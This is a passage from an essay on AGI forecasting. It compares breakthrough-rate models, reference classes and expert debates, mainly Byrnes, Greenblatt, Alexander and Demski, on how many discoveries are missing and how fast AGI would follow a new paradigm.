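| Multi-layer perceptron | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Using several dates still requires choosing which ones to include. The formula for several events gives a median wait of 11 years if we include all five landmarks since 1967, but 4 years if we start the list in 2010. Both calculations also treat chain of thought as equal to deep learning, which few people would accept. Lists like this one probably include too many recent advances, because people forget smaller advances as time passes.

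Davidson faces the same problem when he sets the first-trial probability. He looks for a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to AGI to suggest how long it might take, and tries four:

| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
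| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten candidates, of which he expects fewer than one in a decade to succeed | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About a 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson finds the first class most relevant, but a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so he lowered his cautious estimate. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. The rate at which they were solved also comes from a time when only humans worked on them, so it would be a poor guide to mathematics in 2026. Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

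Davidson's classes describe whole projects that took decades, so they produce low yearly chances. Alexander's list consists of steps within one project, which happen more often. The list of steps is the better starting point for a plateau-then-jump forecast, because in that scenario most of the work is done and one discovery is missing. Someone who doubts that premise has good reason to use Davidson's classes instead.

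### Advances that people recognise late

A count of past advances includes only those whose importance is already clear. The transformer was published five years before ChatGPT, the first product to make it a commercial success, though specialists noticed its value sooner. An equally important idea might already be in a 2023 paper that few people have read.

We can use the formula to estimate this effect roughly. If it takes five years to recognise such an advance, then in 2026 we know only that none came between 2017 and 2021. The chance that one came in the five years since is 5/(4 + 5), or 56%. If recognition takes two years, the chance is 2/9, or 22%. So a forecaster who uses Alexander's method should take seriously the possibility that an advance as important as the transformer has already been made. This makes the expected date of the discovery earlier, and it also makes the years without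 a recognised advance weaker evidence of a low rate than they appear.

Davidson's count is safer in this respect. People argue about the definition of AGI, but they are much less likely to overlook AGI for five years than a promising paper. But his method ignores every sign of progress before AGI arrives.

### Whether a "first trial" means anything

Taken literally, Davidson's basic model implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year, because each year without success lowers the estimated chance for the next, even though nobody could have built AGI on the computers of 1957. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly objects that better technology should make later attempts more likely to succeed, so they are not repeats of the same trial.

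Davidson argues that this unrealistic picture of repeated trials matters little. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is equivalent to saying in 1956 that AGI had a 50% chance of taking less than 300 years. A forecaster can choose that long-run figure directly instead of choosing a first-year probability. This also removes another problem with Laplace's rule, which gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years if a trial lasts a year but 99% if it lasts a month. Once the forecaster has fixed the chance over a long period, using shorter trials makes almost no difference.

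He also tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success almost impossible. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%, so lowering the chance in the early years raised it in later ones. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. In these models, he assumed no knowledge of how many achievements were still missing in 2020.

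This defence justifies the shape of the curve but not the choice of 300 years. A forecaster who thinks that, as of 1956, the wait had a 50% chance of being under 100 years gets a chance of 1/170 for the coming year instead of 1/370, and we cannot tell from the record of failures which estimate is right.

Davidson makes the opposite objection to Lindy-style reasoning, that it uses too little prior knowledge. If a building has stood for a month, it would be silly to predict that it will stand for only one more, because we know that most buildings last much longer. The objection is strongest when the last advance is very recent, so it is a good reason to ignore the top row of the table of advances, where chain of thought's age of two years implies an 83% chance of a comparable advance within ten years. The objection is weaker for the transformer, which came seven years after deep learning, so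 a wait of nine years is not obviously too short. But the gap before deep learning was 43 years, and a forecaster who takes that as typical will expect a longer wait.

### Harder discoveries and more people looking

If researchers make the easy discoveries first, each discovery should take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as they age, and that this keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The field of AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and he expects AI systems to help with the research, so he treats his waiting times as an upper bound.

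Davidson includes the same two forces in his model, which treats each researcher-year, or one year of one person's work, as a trial. He draws on economic studies of twentieth-century research, when technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate but needed an exponentially growing number of researchers to keep doing so. He therefore assumes that each 1% increase in the total work done so far has the same chance of producing AGI, which makes the hundredth researcher-year far more likely to produce it than the millionth.

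On this assumption, a field that grows by a steady percentage gets the same number of trials every year, and running out of ideas doesn't lower its chance of success. If the number of AI researchers stopped growing after years of 11% growth, the number of trials each year would halve in about ten years, because each year's effort would be a smaller share of the growing total.

Alexander's upper bound therefore depends on the field continuing to grow. The bound is plausible for the next few years, when a larger field could well find the next idea faster than it found the last one. It is much weaker for the long waits at the far end of his curve, because the number of human researchers cannot keep growing by 11% a year for decades.

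## One missing breakthrough or several

A breakthrough rate translates directly into a forecast of when AGI arrives only if one discovery is enough. If AGI needs two or three, the typical wait gets longer, and the chance of AGI in the next few years falls by an even larger factor.

### What each extra breakthrough adds

Suppose each missing breakthrough has a rate of 10% a year, and ignore the lag. Researchers may have to make the discoveries in sequence, because they can't start looking for the second until they have the first. Two discoveries in sequence are still incomplete after t years if researchers have made none or only one, and the chance of that is

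e^(−rt) × (1 + rt).

For three discoveries, the bracket becomes 1 + rt + (rt)²/2, where the last term covers the chance of having made exactly two.

If researchers already know which breakthroughs are missing, they can search for all of them in parallel. Each search has a 1 − e^(−rt) chance of succeeding within t years, and multiplying these chances gives the chance that all of them have succeeded by then.

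| Breakthroughs missing | Median wait, in sequence | Chance within five years, in sequence | Median wait, in parallel | Chance within five years, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6.9 years | 39% | 6.9 years | 39% |
| Two | 16.8 years | 9% | 12.3 years | 15% |
| Three | 26.7 years | 1.4% | 15.8 years | 6% |

If AGI needs two breakthroughs in sequence instead of one, the median wait is 2.4 times as long, and the chance of finishing within five years is less than a quarter of what it would be with one. AGI can arrive early only if every discovery comes early, so a short forecast depends heavily on the chance that only one is missing. A forecaster who gives equal odds to one, two and three breakthroughs has a 17% chance of finishing within five years, and nearly four-fifths of that comes from the one-breakthrough case.

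The figures for parallel searches depend on the second search bringing in more researchers. If the same people instead split evenly between the two problems, and their chance of success is proportional to their numbers, each search has a rate of 5%. The first discovery then comes at a combined rate of 10%. Everyone moves to the remaining problem and solves it at a rate of 10%, so the median time to solve both is 16.8 years, the same as when the problems are worked on one after the other.

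Real obstacles also differ in difficulty, and when researchers work on them in parallel, the hardest one largely determines the wait. If one discovery has a rate of 30% a year and the other 3%, the median wait for both is 23 years, the same as for the harder one alone. Solving the easier problem next year would be progress, but it would hardly change the date AGI arrives.

A long list of missing discoveries doesn't have to mean a long wait either. If three discoveries must come in sequence and each has a 39% chance per year once the one before it is made, the median wait for all three is the same as for a single discovery with a 10% chance per year. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of how hard the missing discoveries are as well as how many there are.

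### A forecast built from counting insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a research organisation, published a model that treats AGI as the result of accumulating insights, and later revised it. According to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, the group listed past discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 neural network design that helped retain information over long sequences. It then fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945, thereby assuming that new insights will keep coming at a steady pace.

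To get a date from that pace, a forecaster also needs to know what share of the necessary insights people have found. Users of the model can enter their own beliefs about this share or use a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail. In its standard form, the chance that AGI needs more than m times as many insights as people have found so far is m^(−α), where α controls how thick the tail is. If α is 1, there is a 50% chance that people have found at least half of the insights and a 10% chance that they have found less than a tenth.

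Epoch AI tabulated the model's output as a 4% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The median date was after the year 3000.

We can roughly reconstruct these low numbers. If the count of insights started from zero in 1945, the chance that AGI has not arrived t years after 2018 is (73/(73 + t))^α, which has the same form as Sevilla and Erdil's rule for waiting times. Setting α to 0.22 gives 3%, 8% and 15% for the three dates, very close to the table. But an α of 0.22 also implies a 50% chance that people had found less than about 4% of the necessary insights by 2018, and a 36% chance that they had found less than 1%. So the low numbers come mostly from the assumption about what share of the insights had been found by 2018, and the historical list contains no information about that share.

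The steady pace is doubtful too. Epoch AI points out that discoveries may get harder and that growing investment may speed them up. The straight line also counts a modest improvement as much as an idea that changes the whole field. When Epoch AI's staff rated five forecasting models for trustworthiness, they gave this one an average weight of 3%. The favourite, which estimates the computation AGI needs by comparison with biology, received 50%.

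The insights model dates from before ChatGPT, so its percentages are too old to use as a current forecast. It is still a useful example of how much a forecast depends on the number of missing discoveries when the forecaster has almost no evidence about that number.

### Many missing ideas, or a few more changes of method

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, debated whether there is any such evidence. Demski began with a probability of 50% to 60% that superintelligence would arrive by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen put it at 1% or less.

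Benson-Tilsen argued that a strong mind probably needs several algorithmic ideas that nobody has had yet. Evolution found them through an enormous search that could test each small change over an animal's whole life. AI researchers mostly get feedback from short tasks and small training runs, so he expects them to find the ideas that produce results quickly and miss others. He thinks more computing power is very unlikely to produce a mind without the right ideas.

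To the objection that LLMs already do a huge range of things, Benson-Tilsen replied that they do so by distilling what people have written, and people write down very little of how they think. A published proof, for example, leaves out most of the false starts and discarded ideas that led to it. In his view, people concluded from LLMs that AI had become surprisingly general, but they should also have concluded that many tasks require less general intelligence than they had believed. He concluded that a forecast should be spread over a long period because nobody knows how many ideas are missing.

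Demski agreed that the LLMs of 2025 were poor at original work and needed far more data than people do, but he doubted that these faults were fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained models of the same basic design on roughly the amount of language a person learns from. With some changes to the design and repeated passes over the data, the models reached the level of GPT-2, an LLM from 2019. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski considered the result good for such small budgets and thought that more money might lead to much better ones.

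His main evidence was that AI companies had already changed methods twice when an old one was nearing its limit. A model trained only to imitate human text is limited by what people can write. The chatbots of 2022 added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. The reasoning models of September 2024 added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, which can raise the limit well above human performance.

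Mateusz, who attended an earlier live debate between the two, objected that this was a game of whack-a-mole. If Benson-Tilsen kept naming faults and Demski kept suggesting repairs, Demski should expect further faults that nobody had thought of. Mateusz borrowed the argument from AI safety debates, where people use it to argue that patching known dangers one by one is not enough.

Demski replied that the two cases differ because capability researchers can retry. One missed problem with a superintelligent AI could be fatal, whereas a failed attempt to make AI more capable wastes some time and money. Researchers can therefore keep solving problems one at a time until none are left, without a complete theory of intelligence.

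The reply is a good argument that AGI is possible without such a theory, but retries take time. If researchers can see each obstacle only after removing the previous one, they have to make the discoveries in sequence. Demski estimated that companies had changed methods about once every two years, or at a rate of 50% a year. At that rate, the median wait is 1.4 years if one more change is needed, 5.3 years for three and 19 years for ten. So even if he is right about the pace, the date depends on the number of obstacles, and we can't tell from the two past changes how many are left.

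Demski had much the same difficulty. At his two-year pace, he expected only one or two more changes before AI systems became a major help with research. Either those changes would have to be enough, or larger training runs would have to succeed on their own before money ran short around 2028. Benson-Tilsen disputed that the yearly chance would then fall sharply. Demski had already put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at no more than 10% if the only change was a 568-fold increase in the size of training runs. By the end of the debate, he had lowered his overall estimate to about 30%.

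Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how hard the missing ideas are to find. Benson-Tilsen said that a researcher usually has no ideas of this kind in a lifetime, or one with luck, and that companies like OpenAI weren't looking for them. He didn't count training on human ratings and on checkable problems as this kind of progress. Demski answered that fields differ, and that in AI people can try an idea and quickly see whether it works. He also suspected that many good ideas were unused because implementing them took years.

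His account of the past is convincing on one point, that companies changed methods quickly when they had a promising alternative. But both alternatives were additions to LLMs, so their quick adoption is weak evidence about how quickly companies would find a replacement for LLMs if they needed one.

### Limitations that have since disappeared

Some of the LLM faults that Benson-Tilsen and Demski discussed in July 2025 no longer exist. Demski complained that when he asked an LLM to prove a new theorem, it would produce a plausible argument with a basic error, usually assuming the conclusion, and that newer models only made the error harder to spot. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that so impressed Marcus. Demski had guessed that the fault came from training models to satisfy the user rather than admit uncertainty, and that better training could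 fix it. His view that the fault wasn't fundamental has held up well, since Claude is still an LLM.

A commenter on the debate thought the bigger problem was pursuing goals over long periods. At the time, AI models were failing to run a vending machine business or finish a Pokémon game. The commenter promised to accept forecasts that AGI would arrive soon if AI could complete realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. AI agents now often finish software tasks of that length.

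Benson-Tilsen had made three predictions about what LLMs probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- invent, on their own, many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians
- do insightful science on their own
- match the LLMs of the time with 300 times less training data (he later thought 1,000 or 3,000 times would express his view better)

The prediction about science is now hard to defend, at least for mathematics, where AI systems have answered, or helped people answer, questions that had been open for decades, and in one case for more than 150 years. The prediction about concepts is harder to judge, because a concept's value becomes clear when other mathematicians build on it, which takes time. The third prediction is about how much data a model needs to learn, so new proofs aren't evidence for or against it.

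These successes should lower anyone's estimate of how much is missing, because each removes a reason for thinking LLMs lack something essential. Benson-Tilsen could answer that proving theorems also turned out to need less general intelligence than people thought. He might be right, but if he can say the same about every new success, none of them can count against his view. The prediction about data is valuable because a model that learned as much from so little would clearly contradict him.

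### What researchers think is missing

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They could have given this answer because they thought AGI needs a breakthrough, which the survey is often cited to show, or because they expected a few more changes like those Demski described. The survey also predates the advances of 2026.

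Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, comes close to naming a single missing discovery. In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations, and called this "a very fundamental thing". According to Artificial Intelligence Monaco's *Ilya Sutskever on Superintelligence*, he believes that some principle of machine learning explains the human ability, and he has a view of what it is but won't disclose it for competitive reasons. If he is right, he may already have the crucial idea.

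Sutskever also expects companies to change how they look for progress. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that research drove progress from 2012 until 2020, that scaling then took over until 2025, and that research will lead again from 2026. That shift would make a discovery more likely, though his dates are approximate and he has a company to promote that is built on this belief.

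LeCun names one broad obstacle, but his cautious five-year outlook from April 2026 implies that he doesn't expect a single quick fix. Marcus lists several abilities that AI still lacks. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found yet.

The number of abilities AI systems lack can differ from the number of breakthroughs needed to supply them. Better generalisation might also improve planning and reduce careless errors, so one breakthrough could supply several missing abilities. A single ability, such as memory, could also require several breakthroughs.

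Hassabis makes this distinction himself. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis* (April 2026), he named continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and more consistent performance as unsolved. He was "pretty sure" that existing techniques would be part of AGI, but said that they might reach it with incremental innovation or that there might still be "one or two big ideas left". A summary by the software company Epsilla (2026) puts the odds between these two possibilities at 50/50.

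Hassabis's list is close to the one he gave in January 2025, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, but his forecast has changed a great deal. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that he said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it might come around 2030. By October he expected it in two to three years. In *'It's Soon'*, Kanchwala (2026) quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer," and notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.

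24matins attributes the change partly to progress in AI agents. That progress would be a good reason to move the date if Hassabis has become more confident that existing methods will be enough, but a much weaker reason if he still thinks a big idea is missing, though agents may help researchers look for it.

If we treat his October forecast as a median of two and a half years and ignore the lag, one missing idea would have to arrive at a rate of 28% a year. Two ideas in sequence would each need a rate of 67% a year, or an average wait of about 18 months per idea. Alexander's method initially gives only 11% a year for an advance as large as the transformer. So a forecast of two to three years makes most sense for someone who thinks that existing methods will probably be enough, or that the missing ideas are much smaller than the transformer.

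## How soon AGI would follow the breakthrough

AGI can't arrive until someone has turned the last discovery it needs into a working system. Estimates of how long that step would take range from less than a week to about a decade. People disagree mostly about what a new method would look like in its first year or two.

### What the lag does to a forecast

If AGI can come only through a breakthrough, a known lag between the breakthrough and AGI moves every date in the forecast later by the length of that lag. An uncertain lag also spreads the dates out unevenly. In this example the breakthrough rate is 10% a year, and the figures are years from the start of 2027.

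| Lag | 10% chance of AGI by | Median | 90% chance by | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 6.9 | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| Five years | 6.1 | 11.9 | 28.0 | 15.0 |
| One year or nine, equally likely | 3.2 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 15.0 |

Replacing a fixed five-year lag with an uncertain one moves the 10% date nearly three years earlier but the 90% date less than one year later. In the late scenarios, the breakthrough itself takes decades, so a few years of uncertainty about the lag add little. The lag therefore matters much more for preparing for an early arrival than for estimating the latest plausible date.

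If present methods might also reach AGI, the lag between the breakthrough and AGI delays only one of the two routes. In the earlier example with both routes possible and a 5% breakthrough rate, removing the three-year lag would make the median arrival date only 1.4 years earlier.

People also measure the lag from different points. It begins with the discovery, which may go unnoticed for years, but Steven Byrnes, who argues for the shortest lag, counts from when the new method first produces impressive results.

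### The case for almost no lag

The first premise of the argument Byrnes set out in June 2025 is that the brain is proof that a better learning method exists. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure, and he thinks they all run more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for building the cortex have to fit into about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved for. He therefore believes that intelligence has a simple core that has yet to be discovered, and he expects it to be far more efficient than LLMs.

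Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that LLMs also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took many years of research to reach their current level. He also thinks the brain is much more complicated than an LLM. His reply leaves open whether the method exists, but it weakens the argument that a simple method would be quick to develop.

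A more familiar objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes compared the method to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize and whose proof might still turn out to be elegant. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis seventeen months later. It remains a good example of a problem that stayed open for a very long time. But the proof makes it harder to believe, as Byrnes did, that LLMs would help find the new method only in the way that search engines and programming tools do.

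His second premise is that LLMs will never become this better method. He stated this as a belief and didn't argue for it at length. His main reason is that imitating human text limits LLMs, and he doesn't expect further training on checkable problems to remove that limit. The test he suggested is to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

The new proofs are evidence against such a limit, though nobody has passed his company test with an LLM. Greenblatt was never convinced of the limit. He estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance it will have come basically from scaling up LLMs. He also said his views on the lag don't depend much on this, because he expects a new paradigm to develop gradually as well.

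The third premise determines the lag. Byrnes estimates that getting from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper estimate for the calendar time. At the lower end, a single training run might reach both the first impressive results and superintelligence in the same week.

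Byrnes expects this because the new method would have to learn without copying. An LLM can repeat an expert's explanation without understanding it, so it becomes useful early. A brain-like system would have to build up its own understanding, as children do. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no sign language created one, which imitation can't explain. And because LLMs already exist, nobody will be impressed by a new method until it does something they can't. By then, Byrnes argues, it would have overcome every obstacle he can think of on the way to superintelligence. Developers could make it larger and faster and run many copies. He sees no problem that would remain at that point and take hundreds of person-years to solve.

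### Thirty person-years or millions

Byrnes contrasts his estimate with the millions of person-years that he says *AI 2027* assumes for the same gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the part of *AI 2027* that he means, estimated how long each stage would take if only humans did the research, with a fixed number of researchers and no increase in training compute. Their medians were:

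- 4 years from an AI that matches the best human coders to one that matches the best AI researchers
- 19 years from there to an AI vastly better than any human at AI research
- 95 years from there to superintelligence

These add up to 118 years. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is 118,000 person-years, and reaching "millions" would require at least 8,500 researchers. But the 80% range for the last stage alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a superhuman coder, while Byrnes starts from a much lower bar, which he says LLMs have already passed. The 118,000 person-years is already nearly 4,000 times his upper estimate, and it would be larger if measured from his starting point.

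Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence at about a year because they expected AI to do most of the research. Byrnes also expects superintelligence to arrive quickly, but because he thinks there will be very little research left to do after the breakthrough. If AI turned out to be poor at research, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast would lengthen by decades, while Byrnes's would hardly change.

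### Weaker versions and hybrids

Greenblatt's main objection to the third premise is that a bad version of a technology usually comes before a good one. Researchers would first have a partial or inefficient form of the new method that was already useful. Another participant in the discussion supported this by arguing that evolution can only keep changes that help at each step, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they were added.

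A third participant replied with the example of the steam engine. Inventors developed it through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position.

Byrnes accepts that weaker versions would come first, but he thinks few people would care about them because they would be worse than LLMs. He also thinks the time between "worse than LLMs" and "superintelligent" could be very short. The disagreement is therefore about how much useful capability lies between those two levels. Greenblatt asked why there should be a lot of work before the first impressive result and so little after it. Byrnes's answer depends mostly on his claim that the new method can't learn by imitation.

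Greenblatt also disputed that claim. He thinks developers could combine almost any new method with LLM-style training, which would make early versions useful sooner and progress smoother. People learn partly by imitation, and they might do better if they could absorb as much text as an LLM.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a module in Alice's brain makes her repeat whatever Bob said in a given situation. She would lose the habit of saying "huh?" when she didn't understand him, so she would probably learn less. Greenblatt replied that LLMs do more than repeat. Training on random computer code, for example, makes them better at many other things.

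Byrnes has the harder claim to defend, because he needs every combination to be no better than an LLM, while Greenblatt needs only some useful combination to exist. But if Byrnes is right about this, there may be no useful early versions to serve as a warning.

### How much compute the first version needs

Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card could eventually train a human-level system, with about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Greenblatt expects the first versions to be far less efficient and suggests they might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. In that case, a system built on a huge cluster would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

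Their estimates differ by a factor of about 15,000. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Byrnes's figure is 2 × 10²². One participant in the discussion put a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³, which makes Greenblatt's figure 3 × 10²⁶, or 15 times GPT-4's. A large AI company could afford that, but a small group of researchers could not. Greenblatt's objection therefore mainly affects who builds AGI first and how visible the attempt is, and doesn't necessarily add many years before AGI arrives.

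Closing a 1,000-fold gap would take longer. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, cites a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, 2025). At that pace, closing the gap would take 6.3 years. For 2023 to 2025, MIRI estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall each year, which would close the gap in 1.7 to 2.5 years. These faster rates are for developers catching up with a level of ability that others had already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

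In February 2026, Byrnes returned to the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and argued that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a method allows. Byrnes estimated that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, had reduced the training compute needed by only about a factor of ten.

One of his checks used nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggested that this 600-fold saving could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from tuning the software to the machines. If a brain-like system doesn't depend on training data, it wouldn't get the savings from better data, so there would be less left to improve after the discovery.

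Byrnes relied heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). An earlier study had estimated that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. As Byrnes reads the paper, most of the rest comes from two changes that help more as models grow: the switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against data. Critics replied that small experiments could miss other improvements that also help more in larger models.

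Even if Byrnes's factor of ten is right, it works out at about 30% a year, which could mean either that little was left to improve or that improvement is slow. If a new method started 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, closing the gap at 30% a year would take 26 years. So the history of LLMs supports a short lag only if the first working version of the new method is already close to its best. Byrnes doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence.

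### What AlphaGo Zero shows

Byrnes and Greenblatt both draw on DeepMind's programs for the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

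Its successor, AlphaZero, learns in the same way, and Byrnes used it as his model for the new paradigm. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then takes very little more.

Greenblatt noted that AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating rose from about 2400 to 4000 between hours 15 and 40 of training, while the compute it had used grew less than threefold. He equated this gain with going from roughly the 1,000th best human to somewhat better than the best. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games.

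Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025) compares AlphaGo Zero with LLMs by measuring ability in standard deviations above the typical person in a field. In a profession of two million people, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th, and someone five above ranks first. AlphaGo Zero gained perhaps two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, while LLMs gained a little over one.

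Greenblatt concluded that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more compute. He estimated that LLMs improve by 1.2 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 38,000 times more. So if a new paradigm learned like AlphaGo Zero, it would pass through the human range much faster than LLMs do, as Byrnes expects. But even a 30-fold increase would be substantial for a company already using its largest cluster.

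Greenblatt warned that progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast. The final AlphaGo Zero, which used a larger network and trained for 40 days, apparently needed more compute than a smaller version to reach the same ratings.

The training time also leaves out the years of work before the run. DeepMind's first AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and the next version beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. In January 2017 AlphaGo Master, which combined AlphaGo Zero's algorithm with human games and hand-designed features, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The public therefore saw weaker versions and a hybrid before the purest form of the method, as Greenblatt would predict.

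The hybrid's record also supports Byrnes on one point, because human data made early versions useful but added nothing that the final system needed. When Silver and colleagues trained a similar network to imitate human players, it played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero eventually beat Master by 89 games to 11.

Go is also unusually easy for a program to learn quickly. The rules are exact, each game has a clear winner, and the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A general system learning to run a company, for example, would get much slower and less certain feedback, so it would learn more slowly unless it needed far fewer examples, which Byrnes expects.

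Byrnes later used a different comparison, likening LLMs to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this implies a much less sudden transition, in which LLMs automate a large share of human work and the new method then takes a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people.

### A pause without a jump

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that new paradigms have mattered in the past because they let scaling continue after an older method stopped turning extra compute into better results. He therefore expects a breakthrough only to end a pause in progress, which would then resume at its old pace, without a jump or a long development period.

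On this view, the lag between the breakthrough and AGI depends on how far LLMs had got before they stalled. If they were on track to reach AGI in 2031 but stall in 2028, three years of progress remain, so AGI comes three years after the breakthrough.

The assumed starting point is plausible and compatible with Byrnes's view. Companies won't switch to a new method until it matches LLMs, so on a graph of the best available AI, any replacement would seem to start roughly where LLMs stopped. The assumption that it would then improve at the same pace as LLMs is harder to justify. The transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grew with scale, so switching to it gave researchers more from each increase in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds the same pattern in many past improvements to LLM training. Overall progress may still have stayed smooth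 through such changes, but that would need to be checked against the historical record.

### If the breakthrough came in 2030

To compare the three positions, suppose the breakthrough comes at the start of 2030. Applying Alexander's forecast also requires a date for AGI if nothing goes wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he gives 2031 as his most likely scenario and 2034 as his median. The median already allows for obstacles, so 2031 better reflects an uninterrupted trend. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a lower bar than being able to do virtually any cognitive task.

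| Position | AGI arrives | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2030 to 2032 | Within the same two years |
| Greenblatt | Mid-2030 to about 2033, with some chance of 2040 | Later, as efficiency improves |
| Alexander, if LLMs stalled a few months earlier | About 2031 | About four years after AGI |
| Alexander, if LLMs stalled at the start of 2028 | About 2033 | About four years after AGI |

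Byrnes's dates apply if the new method produces its first impressive results in 2030. If the idea is only published in 2030, the dates move later by however many years it stays obscure. Greenblatt didn't forecast AGI from the date of a breakthrough, so his row shows his general range for takeoff, which is six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. Alexander's four years is his median for the time from AGI to AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields, which is close to superintelligence.

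All three imply that AGI would probably follow the breakthrough within a few years, so a forecaster who trusts any of them should spend more effort estimating when the breakthrough will happen than how long AGI will take after it. The main reason to allow for a much longer lag is that LeCun expects the development work to take a long time.

Greenblatt gave the extreme form of Byrnes's scenario about a 3% chance. In it, a small team with fewer than 32 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He thought a less extreme jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, had about a 10% chance of happening before AI could fully automate AI research.

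One of his reasons was that companies have invested enormous sums in AI. He thought this was about twice as likely if AI advances gradually as if superintelligence appears suddenly. Someone who was 90% sure of a sudden arrival should therefore drop to about 82%. But the investment is weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because he can attribute it to LLMs and still expect something else to replace them.

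### From the transformer to ChatGPT

The best-known precedent for the lag is the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up and wouldn't have to do so again. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. Byrnes makes a similar point about the period from 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, when the field had to build huge data centres and train many specialists. Greenblatt also allows that existing data centres could speed up the early scaling of a new method.

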